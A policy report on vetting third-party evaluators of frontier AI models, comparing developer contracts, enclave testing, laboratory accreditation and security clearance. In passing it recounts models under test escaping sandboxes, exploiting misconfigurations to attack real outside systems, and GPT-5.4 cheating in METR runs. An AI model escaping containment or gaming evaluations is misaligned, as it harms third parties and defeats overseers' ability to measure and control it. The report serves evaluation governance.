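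Anthropic names no one to check compliance. The partner verifies its own sandbox and uses its own monitor to watch the run. Anthropic promises to take part only when a test of a pre-release model needs the internet, in which case it works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. This exception could become common. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that measuring what a model can do requires conditions as close as possible to the actual threat. He and others have suggested that some tests may need controlled internet access.

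Anthropic says it follows the same practices in its own tests. When it searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, however, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of outside systems, but the findings are a reason to have an inspector check even well-intentioned organizations.

The practices are also narrow, in that they cover containment in cyber tests but barely address secrecy. They would not have stopped the theft of METR's key in March, because the key leaked outside any test environment. They also do little to protect a biology evaluator that holds a key to a helpful-only model and could lose it the same way.

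### What OpenAI and the industry's forum ask

Contracts deal with secrecy more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. An evaluator promises to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and to enforce procedures that minimize the chance of unauthorized use. Under the excerpted terms, the evaluator chooses those procedures.

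The broad definition of confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the contract. One excerpt requires the evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Another, apparently from a different kind of agreement, lets researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a model version that OpenAI has released to the public. Under the second excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results.

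These clauses protect OpenAI's secrets in detail but contain no comparable protection for a company whose website a model attacks. OpenAI chose the excerpts to explain its rules on confidentiality and publication, so the full contracts may include more protection for such a company.

OpenAI's guide of May 2026, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, addresses a different problem, whether a test result is valid. It asks evaluators to say which of three claims a test supports: that a model has a capability, that a safeguard withstands an attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. Each claim calls for a different harness. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do should give it the best tools and budget a capable user would have, while one comparing models should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed.

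The guide gives examples of how much these choices matter. When UK AISI raised the budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and threw out successes gained by cheating.

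All this concerns competence, and an accreditor could use much of it. The guide offers almost nothing on containment, but the field's thinking changed quickly. OpenAI lists unsolvable tasks as a hazard because they make a model look weaker than it is. Three months later, Anthropic warned that such tasks can push a model into attacking systems outside the test.

OpenAI began to catch up in August, after the incidents at UK AISI and Irregular. It said it would review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and handles requests for internet access, as well as its expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a test. It also said it would set clearer rules for reporting incidents, which would cover something that Anthropic's practices leave out. UK AISI stopped its runs on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI until August 3 that an OpenAI model had been involved. OpenAI has also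 said it will give testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work, which, as written, are weaker than the commitment Anthropic asks for.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which predates all of these changes, is the nearest thing to a common industry position. Under its short "security readiness" principle, evaluators should follow strict data-handling protocols, keep confidentiality agreements and use robust access controls. Developers should give them only the minimum information necessary, and evaluators who test models with fewer safeguards should provide "sufficient security guarantees". The forum does not define "strict", "robust" or "sufficient". Its report describes what member companies do or have considered, and does not set a pass-or-fail standard for evaluators.

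| | Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | OpenAI, November 2025 to November 2026 | Anthropic's partner practices, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Agreements, with no model terms | Detailed clauses; written approval before most publication | Not covered |
| Staff vetting | Not covered | No general rule in the published terms; approves individuals in at least one on-site pilot | Not covered |
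| Information security | Data handling and access controls, undefined | Procedures that the evaluator chooses; recommended controls promised | Keys kept outside the sandbox |
| Containment | Not covered | Under review from August | Isolation, rehearsed escapes, scope, live monitoring |
| Quality of tests | General principles | Detailed guide | Tasks must be solvable |

The row on staff vetting is the emptiest. None of these published terms requires a background check, although a contractor was reportedly among those who accessed Mythos Preview without permission. A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue over a leak, which may deter careful professionals but does less to prevent leaks caused by carelessness. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest borrowing the training that auditors get in other fields, including breach simulations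 and a set procedure for reporting suspected leaks. They add that confidentiality terms should not weaken whistleblower protections.

### Arranging the test so that trust matters less

Besides vetting evaluators, a developer can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting the information an evaluator could leak. It can hold the test on its own premises, restrict what an evaluator can do remotely, or run the test inside hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other.

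Tlaie and Farrell prefer testing on the developer's premises because the weights and training data stay under the developer's control. In March 2025 they considered this unfeasible for now, because governments might see foreign inspectors as spies and no international body exists to send neutral ones. These objections apply mainly to inspections across borders. Voluntary on-site work has since begun, and the protocols in OpenAI's November pilot provide for a secure on-site environment.

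Evaluators who work inside a developer can also see things that remote testing misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Rules that protect secrets also limit what the evaluator can find out. Apollo's staff at OpenAI must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation with any employee it has not pre-approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that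 assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some restriction is reasonable, since an AI company's internal chat presumably contains a lot of material unrelated to safety. But as Von Arx said, employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked, and a developer with something to hide would want the same restrictions.

On-site testing does little for containment by itself. The models that reached Hugging Face escaped from an environment that OpenAI ran.

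Restricted remote access is the more common arrangement. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and limits which queries the evaluator can send, how fast, and from which accounts. It can also log every request. Tlaie and Farrell recommend slowing the connection too, because this makes stealing the weights impractical. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but at one megabit per second the copying would take about three months, long enough for someone to notice.

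None of this stops a thief with a valid key from using the model, as happened to METR. Tight query limits would reduce the damage, but they would also hinder evaluations that need thousands of runs.

### How an enclave evaluation works

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer chip. Programs inside it can process data that even the machine's operator cannot read. Unlike ordinary access, an enclave could let a developer keep its weights private while also keeping the evaluator's questions out of the next model's training data.

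In the hypothetical test below, a biosecurity group has 500 secret questions and a developer has an unreleased model. The test combines an enclave with two other measures from Tlaie and Farrell: fingerprint checks on the model and limits on what the output reveals.

1. The two sides agree on a short program and both read its code. The program loads a model, asks it the questions, grades the answers against a rubric, and outputs one score for each of five topics.
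2. The server's operator loads the program into the enclave. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it read, so nobody can swap in a program that copies the questions.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and the group encrypts its questions, in such a way that only this enclave can decrypt them.
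4. The program runs. The operator, which may be the developer itself, sees only encrypted data.
5. The enclave releases the five scores along with a fingerprint of the model, and erases the rest. If the developer later has to show which model it released, the group can check that it was the one tested.

Both sides learn the model's score on one topic, say 62 percent, without the developer seeing the questions or the group having access to the weights.

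Even five scores can reveal information about individual answers. If the group could rerun the program with one question removed, the change in the score would show how the model did on that question. To prevent this, the developer can limit the number of runs or add a little random noise to the scores, a technique called differential privacy. Noise makes the scores less exact, which matters if the model is close to a danger threshold.

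Model size may be a harder limit. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect both sides' inputs, but said in March 2025 that it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. A frontier model also runs across many chips, so the protection has to cover the links between them. The best-equipped attackers might still get secrets out of an enclave by measuring its power use or timing. Tlaie and Farrell judged homomorphic encryption, an alternative that computes on data without decrypting it, far from ready for modern language models.

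Better hardware could remove the limit on size, but an enclave could still keep evaluators from reviewing the samples that make a test informative. In its guide, OpenAI tells evaluators to review samples every time they run an assessment. If an enclave had released only a score for METR's test of GPT-5.4, the reported result would have been 13 hours, and nobody could have discovered that the better figure was six. The two sides could agree to release the transcripts to the evaluator, but a developer that regards its model's chain of thought as a trade secret would then give up some of what the enclave was meant to protect.

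Interactive tests suit enclaves even less well. An expert trying to break a safeguard reads each reply before writing the next prompt. An agent in a hacking exercise needs tools and target machines, which must either sit inside the enclave or exchange messages with it. The monitor that Anthropic wants on every cyber test would also have to be inside, because an enclave hides a model's misbehavior from outsiders as effectively as it hides the weights. For now enclaves look best suited to fixed sets of questions, where secrecy is the main concern, but the confirmed damage to outsiders in 2026 came from agents.

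### How far contracts can go

Contracts have worked better since July than a skeptic might have predicted. Anthropic set new conditions and resumed testing within about a month of public disclosure. The conditions are more detailed than few legislatures would attempt, covering even the grammar of a prompt, and the company can revise them whenever a new model behaves in a new way. It can also cut off a partner's access immediately, without a hearing.

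Evaluators have also changed their own practices. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests. The institute made these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and with no license at stake, and it resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

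However, all of these improvements came after the damage. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The risk was foreseeable, since an inspector would worry first about a hacking agent being connected to the internet by mistake. The developers could have demanded a check and seem not to have done so effectively, though no government had demanded one either.

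The conditions also differ between developers. An evaluator with four customers may have firm commitments to one, recommended controls from another, and private terms with the rest. If it uses the same sandbox for all of them, building it to the strictest customer's requirements protects everyone. If it builds a separate sandbox for each, the least demanding developer's model gets the weakest containment, and the owners of outside systems have no say in which model that is. OpenAI has said it wants to bring developers, evaluators and national institutes together on shared practices, and it reported in August that Irregular was writing a white paper on safe cyber testing. An agreed text would make the conditions more consistent, but someone would still need to check compliance.

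OpenAI's September principles give a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes and let it request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense when the finding is a flaw that attackers could use. But the company being assessed wrote the rule, and an evaluator that objects can lose its access. Even UK AISI, a government body, cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* notes (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

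Outsiders have little means of judging these conditions because at least some of OpenAI's agreements make their own terms confidential. In an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, more than 100 signatories ask embedded evaluators to disclose the nature of their access and the broader terms of the evaluation, and ask companies to help them do so. Disclosure would show what an evaluator had promised, but checking whether it keeps the promise would require someone independent of both the evaluator and its customer to inspect the sandbox and the logs.

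The premise about contracts is stronger for containment than for the developer's secrets. A developer can enforce contract terms that protect it, but the owners of the systems the models broke into had no contract to enforce.

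## Laboratory accreditation: checking that an evaluator's tests are sound

To earn accreditation, laboratories that test air for asbestos, electric motors for efficiency or encryption products for security let outsiders inspect how they work. Evaluators of frontier models mostly work under private contracts and check themselves, so accreditation seems an obvious practice to adopt.

Laboratory accreditation mainly checks competence, with some attention to confidentiality and impartiality. Its rules were not written for test items that attack a third party's computer, which limits what accreditation could have done about the incidents of 2026.

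### From an international agreement down to one laboratory

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, the organization at the top of the accreditation system, took over from two older bodies, one for laboratories and one for certifiers, on January 1, 2026, according to the international bureau of weights and measures (BIPM, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). It also launched a recognition arrangement, under which national accreditation bodies treat one another's accreditations as equivalent (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026). UKAS, the British accreditation body, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A developer would still be free to refuse to work with an accredited evaluator.

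National accreditation bodies check the laboratories. France has Cofrac, and the United States has several, including the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Accreditation bodies must themselves meet ISO/IEC 17011. Laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025, which applies to any organization doing laboratory work, regardless of how many people it employs (ISO, 2017), so an evaluator with ten employees would not be too small.

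NIST's *On-Site Assessment Report Signature Sheet* (2018), the form that NVLAP's assessors fill in, follows the standard's headings, starting with impartiality. A laboratory has to identify pressures on its judgment, such as a customer that supplies most of its income, and show how it keeps them from affecting results. This requirement is weaker than independence. Leaman and Hackett (2020) make clear in *NIST Handbook 150* that NVLAP accepts manufacturers' in-house laboratories, so a developer's own testing team could in principle apply.

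The laboratory must also protect its customers' information and show that each employee can do their assigned tests. It must validate its methods, which means showing by experiment that they measure what they are supposed to. It must estimate measurement uncertainty, the range around a result within which the true value probably lies. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories, usually through proficiency tests.

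Accreditation covers only the methods or services listed in a document called the laboratory's scope. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in soil can't claim accreditation for lead in water until it has applied to add that test. An evaluator that writes new tests for every model would have to apply each time. Some accreditation bodies offer a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add methods of a kind it has already shown it can validate, and AI evaluators would probably need one.

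Leaman and Hackett say their handbook does not cover safety requirements for operating a laboratory, although handbooks for particular fields may. An assessment would therefore cover containment only if someone wrote it into the accreditation program for AI.

### One applicant, from the form to the follow-up visit

Suppose a British evaluator with ten employees wants accreditation for a few biology tests, and UKAS agrees to consider it. The closest published price is the one that UKAS's *Accreditation costs* calculates for a small soil-testing laboratory at 2026–27 rates.

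The evaluator pays £1,796 to apply and submits its quality manual. For about £4,700, it can also have an optional pre-assessment, in which two assessors visit for a day each and point out gaps before the initial assessment. The initial assessment costs about £9,800. A lead assessor and two technical assessors each spend a day and a half on site. The assessment also includes two days of office work and some time to review the evaluator's corrections.

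If the evaluator resolves every finding, UKAS grants accreditation for four years. UKAS warns that the grant can come six months after the initial assessment. The first surveillance visit follows six months after the grant. There are three of these visits, at about £6,760 each, and they cover only a sample of the accredited tests. A full reassessment costs about £9,460. The total from application to the end of the first cycle is roughly £41,000, excluding the pre-assessment and VAT.

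Accreditation would probably cost an AI evaluator more than the figure in UKAS's example. That figure assumes UKAS won't need outside experts who charge more than £650 a day, and few people are able to judge a frontier evaluation. It also excludes the evaluator's own time.

American fees are similar in size. NIST's *NVLAP Fee Structure* sets $1,000 for an application, $5,750 a year for administration, and between $8,000 and $23,000 for a visit to a laboratory that tests cryptography or other computer security. A full-service cryptography laboratory would pay $18,250 in its first year, before any charges for proficiency tests. By comparison, the thief who took METR's key used model time worth more than thirty times that amount over three weeks.

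eCFR's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), the US government's online text of the program's rules, describes what happens on a visit. Assessors work through a checklist, interview staff, read training records, examine past reports and watch people carry out tests. The laboratory has 30 days to correct any problems or submit a plan for correcting them. NVLAP returns during the first renewal year and every two years after that, and it may also turn up unannounced.

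NVLAP can suspend a laboratory's accreditation if the laboratory stops meeting the requirements. Revocation is slower, because the laboratory has 30 days to appeal to the director of NIST and the revocation does not take effect until the appeal is over.

Accreditation would face two complications specific to AI. Assessors need to see real test reports, but OpenAI's published contract terms treat an evaluator's own work product as confidential. NVLAP promises to protect what it learns as far as the law allows, so the developer's lawyers might agree to an exception if asked. Assessors also visit every site where accredited work takes place, which for an embedded evaluator is the developer's office.

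An American evaluator might wait longer, because NVLAP accredits laboratories only within established programs. NVLAP must create a program when legislation requires one. Otherwise, a company or agency has to request the program, and NVLAP then consults interested parties and decides whether it is needed. Leaman and Hackett stress that NVLAP does not propose programs itself.

### Neighboring standards that are easy to confuse

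An evaluator could truthfully advertise an "ISO certificate" that is unrelated to its tests. Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)* lists the standard that applies to each kind of organization, and several of these standards could have a role in frontier AI.

| Standard | Whom it covers | Possible role in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Evaluators that run tests |
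| ISO/IEC 17043 | Providers of proficiency tests | Whoever compares evaluators' results |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspectors of an evaluator's test environment |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate and verify claims | Auditors of a developer's claims |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Certifiers of management systems | Certifiers of how a company manages its AI work |

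ISO/IEC 42006 is the standard most likely to cause confusion because it has AI in its title. It adds requirements for organizations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI through policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. UKAS has been developing accreditation for these certifiers, and in November 2025 the British standards company BSI announced that it was the first to receive it (BSI, 2025). The accreditation means that BSI is competent to judge a company's management system, but a certificate from BSI would not be evidence that an evaluator's tests are sound.

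The inspection standard may be more useful for containment. Inspection bodies check an installation against stated requirements, much as someone would check an evaluator's sandbox. According to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), the US defense department's cybersecurity program for contractors already requires its outside assessors to meet the inspection standard. A developer could accept an evaluator's biology results on the basis of one accreditation and still want an inspector's report on the network settings.

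### Which AI evaluations count as tests

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 applies to tests in a fairly strict sense. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, treats testing as only one way to evaluate something, in which a specified and repeatable procedure determines a measurable characteristic. Scoring a model on a fixed set of questions fits this definition. An expert who spends a week improvising attacks on a safeguard is also evaluating the model, but the work is not a test in this sense because another expert could not repeat it.

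The written guidance has a similar scope. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies including those of the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside evaluators. It covers automated tests but not agent tests, red teaming, studies of human uplift or tests of how a model tends to behave. Automated tests are a sensible place to start, but agents caused the damage in 2026, and for agents the guidance only refers evaluators to other documents.

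Within its range, the network's advice lines up surprisingly well with what a laboratory assessor would ask for.

| Requirement in ISO/IEC 17025 | Counterpart in the network's advice on automated tests |
|---|---|
| Validated methods | Compare the automated grader with human graders on a representative sample |
| Sampling | Choose enough questions to detect the difference of interest |
| Handling of test items | Check that the provider is serving the model in its normal state, not a degraded one |
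| Technical records | Keep full logs, the model version, the code version and all settings |
| Measurement uncertainty | Repeat each question and report standard errors or confidence intervals |
| Validity of results | Read transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that the model knows it is in a test |

Evaluators adjust their prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, a process known as elicitation. If they make these adjustments using the same questions they use for the final score, they may only have found a prompt that suits those questions. The network calls this mistake common and consequential. It recommends splitting the questions into a few for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score, with no overlap. An assessor could check the split from the records in an afternoon.

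However, the split makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator with 100 questions keeps 25 for the final score, a result of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

AI evaluators can't yet meet the demand for traceability in the ordinary sense. A laboratory's scale is trustworthy because someone calibrated it against a better scale, and so on up to a national standard. No comparable chain exists for measuring a model's ability to help with virology, so two evaluators may both report 60 percent and mean different things by it.

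The UK government considered accreditation for AI assurance firms in general and decided to wait, preferring in the near term to build up a profession of qualified individuals. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that the market is not yet mature enough and that there are too few underlying standards. It also warns that certifying particular assurance processes could imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make firms slow to update their methods. These are good reasons not to accredit "AI evaluation" as a whole, but they are weaker for a narrow scope such as automated chemistry questions, where the steps are already written down.

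### A proficiency test with a disputed answer

Suppose the organizer of a proficiency test gives several evaluators access to the same model and asks what share of the tasks in a large pool it can solve. One laboratory draws 100 tasks at random, and the model solves 62. The organizer's reference comes from 400 other tasks drawn from the same pool, and the model solved 200 of those.

Organizers often score such a comparison with a number called *E*<sub>n</sub>, which divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

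*E*<sub>n</sub> = (*x*<sub>lab</sub> − *x*<sub>ref</sub>) / √(*U*<sub>lab</sub>² + *U*<sub>ref</sub>²)

Here *x* is a result and *U* is its uncertainty, taken as twice the standard error. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The laboratory's is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 0.049, and the reference's is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 0.025. Doubling them gives uncertainties of about 0.097 and 0.05. Then

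*E*<sub>n</sub> = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.097² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.12 / 0.109 ≈ 1.10.

A laboratory fails if its value is above 1 or below −1, so this one fails. It would have passed, with a value of 0.91, if the model had solved 60 tasks instead of 62.

Some good laboratories will fail a test by chance. Because *U* is twice the standard error, a laboratory with nothing wrong has about a 5 percent chance of landing outside the limits on any one test, and more than a one-in-three chance of failing at least one of ten tests. NVLAP denies or suspends accreditation only if the laboratory does not resolve an unsatisfactory result, which seems about right.

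The formula also makes it easier for laboratories with imprecise measurements to pass. If the laboratory had run only 25 tasks and seen 16 successes, its score of 64 percent would have been further from the reference. But its uncertainty would have been about twice as large, and it would have passed comfortably with an *E*<sub>n</sub> of 0.71. A scheme for AI evaluators would therefore also need to set a maximum uncertainty.

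All of this is routine for accreditors, but an appeal from the laboratory that scored 62 percent would be hard to settle. When the test item is a soil sample, the organizer can mix in a known amount of lead, and a laboratory that reports a different amount is wrong. In this AI test, the reference is just another evaluator's result. The failing laboratory may have written better prompts, given the model better tools or let it work longer, which made a large difference in UK AISI's hacking exercise. If so, the reference was wrong and the scheme has given a failing grade to its most skillful participant.

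It would also have encouraged other evaluators to protect their accreditation by staying near the reference score. An evaluator that stops testing once it reaches the expected score will understate what models can do.

The laboratory may equally be at fault. It may have tuned its prompts on the tasks it reported, or the model may have cheated, as GPT-5.4 did in some of METR's runs. *E*<sub>n</sub> is 1.10 in all of these cases, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

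The organizer can solve part of the problem by testing grading and elicitation separately. The international network similarly says that evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way, but that the right way to generate them depends on what the evaluators want to learn. An organizer could send every laboratory the same 300 stored answers, already graded by a panel of experts, and see how closely each laboratory's grading matches the panel's. Experts also disagree with one another, but their grades don't depend on how much effort a laboratory puts into elicitation.

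Elicitation is harder to test because the organizer would need a known answer to check results against, like the known amount of lead in a soil sample. It could measure a model carefully, train a copy to perform worse than it can, and ask laboratories to recover the original score. A laboratory that reported only the copy's weak performance would have missed capability that the organizer knew was there. If a laboratory scored above the original, the organizer would have reason to read the transcripts but not to fail it automatically. An artificial handicap may be easier or harder to overcome than the limits on a real frontier model's performance, so the test would identify weak evaluators more reliably than it would rank strong ones.

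### Schemes for AI testers so far

In August 2026 CREST, an international non-profit for the cybersecurity industry, opened an accreditation called Security Testing of AI for firms that test products built on language models. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, described it as a response to buyers' lack of a recognized way to tell whether a testing firm had the expertise. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and standards of evidence. Tests must cover the whole product, including its data sources, memory, plugins and connections to other systems.

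Applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing, which means authorized attempts to break into a client's systems, or apply for it at the same time. That condition suits a security company but would be an odd requirement for a biology evaluator, and measuring whether a model can help make a pathogen is outside the scheme's purpose. The criteria Compare the Cloud describes also include nothing specific about containing the model. CREST had introduced another AI accreditation in July, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, it concerns how testers use AI in their own work.

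Singapore has gone further toward accrediting AI testers specifically. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), from the country's economic development agency, reported that a program announced in May was due to start by the third quarter. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's claimed testing services against published guidelines and look at its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, so the foundation can update the criteria each year, which suits this field better than a four-year cycle.

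But the program is for companies that test generative AI applications commercially and commit to doing business in Singapore. It does not cover risks that emerge later or from connections to outside systems. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists PwC, Resaro and Vulcan among the firms that had shown interest by the spring, but not METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular.

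Work on the underlying standards is slower. Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, in April 2026 (w.media, *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard*, 2026). NIST plans to submit its own draft to the international committees, but said in its outline that the field was developing too rapidly for the document to be specific or technical. A standard like that can define "testing" and "validation", but it is of little use to an assessor, who needs specific requirements to decide whether a laboratory passes.

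Britain is developing the measurement science first. The government launched a consortium on AI assurance in June, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes a role in it for the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, alongside UK AISI. A national measurement laboratory would be a natural candidate to produce reference models and reference scores.

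### What accredited security laboratories catch and miss

The closest precedent is the testing of encryption products, which accredited laboratories have done for decades while attackers kept learning new methods. Under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that does the encrypting), only a laboratory with NVLAP accreditation may do the testing. As NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains, the laboratory can then submit its results to a NIST program that decides whether to validate the module. The laboratory and NIST each charge for their work.

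The laboratory reports what it found, and a public body decides what follows from it. This division of labor is worth copying in AI testing, where an accredited evaluator could report a model's score without having to declare the model safe.

The laboratories' record is mixed. In the program's early years, NIST reported that about half the modules submitted for testing had security flaws, which their makers then fixed. This is a large benefit, though mostly unseen by the public. But in 2010 the German security firm SySS unlocked FIPS-validated encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The weakness was in the password program on the user's computer, which the laboratory had not tested. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a widely used Infineon code library generated encryption keys that an attacker could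 break. Chips containing the library had passed both FIPS 140 testing and a stricter international evaluation.

These cases are famous, so they are little evidence of how often accredited laboratories fail, but they show two ways that failures happen. The scope was too narrow for the USB drives, while the tests required for the Infineon chips missed a weakness inside a certified product. AI evaluators would be exposed to both problems, and they would also lack a settled standard like FIPS 140 to test against.

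### Which failures of 2026 an assessor could have caught

The open internet connection at Irregular, which let models reach real companies, is the fault that accreditation had the best chance of catching. An assessor who only watched demonstrations would almost certainly have missed it, because at Irregular's rate of under one incident in 10,000 simulations, twenty demonstrations would have had less than a 0.2 percent chance of including one. But assessors also examine facilities and equipment, and an internet connection that customers believe to be closed makes a test unsound, because a model that can get online can look up answers. The network advises evaluators to disable internet access where it isn't essential for this reason. An assessor concerned only with valid results might therefore have found the open connection.

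An accreditation visit might have caught this mistake, but only if the assessor had tested for a connection on the right machines instead of accepting a written statement that there was none. Irregular could also have changed its settings the week after the visit. Anthropic's rule that partners verify isolation before every evaluation is a better safeguard against this mistake than a visit every year or two. An accreditor could help most by checking that the evaluator follows such a rule.

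Method validation might have exposed the flaws in test design. A laboratory that must show its tasks work would try to solve them first, and could have noticed UK AISI's faulty prompt, which led some agents to think there was no permitted solution. It would have been harder to spot that the fictional company's domain name was real. Irregular's engineers missed this when they checked the name, and an assessor visiting for a day and a half would probably have missed it too.

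The standard's rules on defective work could have helped after the first discovery. A laboratory that finds an error has to consider whether it affected earlier results and, where necessary, tell its customers. If an evaluator had four developers as customers, a problem reported by one would lead to a search of the records for all four. In 2026 Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. However, the rule would not have helped anyone notice the first intrusion.

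If Anthropic's own testing team had sought accreditation, an assessor might have caught the broken abort command in the January case, because the command is easy to test and the assessor might well have asked for a demonstration. No routine assessment would have found the unknown software flaw behind the Hugging Face incident.

UK AISI's case is different because it deliberately left its agents online. An assessor would have found the connection and the reasons for it in the documents. Whether those reasons still held for the newest models was a judgment about risk, and ISO/IEC 17025 gives an assessor little basis for overruling it.

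Accreditation would have helped least with the lapses in secrecy. A review of how METR controls its data might have uncovered the misplaced records. But METR lost its key through a researcher's personal cloud server, which someone assessing METR's tests would have had no reason to check.

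## Facility security clearance: treating evaluators like defense contractors

Before granting a facility clearance, which lets an organization receive classified information, governments ask questions such as who ultimately owns the organization and whether one of its engineers is deep in debt. An assessor who checks an evaluator's tests has little reason to ask these questions. But evaluators, like defense contractors, hold secrets whose loss could hurt other people, which is one argument for vetting them the way the Pentagon vets a missile supplier.

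The clearance system exists to protect the government's own information, but nearly everything a private evaluator receives belongs to a company.

### How a US company gets cleared

The US rules are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers them for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. GAO, Congress's audit office, estimates in *Industrial Security* (2026) that DCSA covers 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts.

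Suppose a federal agency wants an American nonprofit with ten employees to test a new model against classified information about cyberattacks. The nonprofit cannot apply for a clearance itself. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires sponsorship by a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance, and the work must require access to classified information. The sponsorship can begin while the nonprofit is still bidding for the contract.

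The nonprofit has 20 days after DCSA accepts the sponsorship to submit its governance documents and forms, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide on a job board for cleared workers. The nonprofit must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. The clearance applies to the organization rather than its building, and Jones quotes a DCSA briefing that ties the decision to the "ownership, authority and control" of the organization's key managers.

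DCSA then looks for foreign ownership, control or influence, known as FOCI. The applicant has to draw a chart of every company above it, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent, and explain matters such as its foreign contracts. Foreign influence doesn't always end the application. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* lists remedies that range from a board resolution to a proxy agreement, in which cleared US citizens exercise the foreign owner's voting rights, though negotiating one adds to the wait.

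The senior manager, the security officer and the official in charge of the insider-threat program always need a clearance. One person can fill more than one of these roles, which helps an organization with ten employees. DCSA decides who else needs a clearance, and it may consider an investor who has a veto on the board. These managers' investigation requests and fingerprints are due by day 45.

Every employee who will see classified information also needs a background investigation, including a review of finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. Nobody gets access until both the organization and the individual have clearances.

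Even then, the nonprofit may not store classified material in its office without a separate approval, and DCSA must also authorize each computer system that will process it. The nonprofit could avoid both steps by working at the agency's site. Allen (2022) calls this a "non-possessing" clearance in *How to become a cleared facility*, a presentation for universities. About 40 percent of cleared facilities hold no classified material.

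A clearance has no expiry date, but DCSA generally aims to review each facility every 12 or 18 months. If a review goes badly, DCSA can invalidate the clearance, which blocks new classified contracts, or revoke it. Jones found 24 invalidations and no revocations in the budget figures for fiscal year 2025.

### Processing times and inspections

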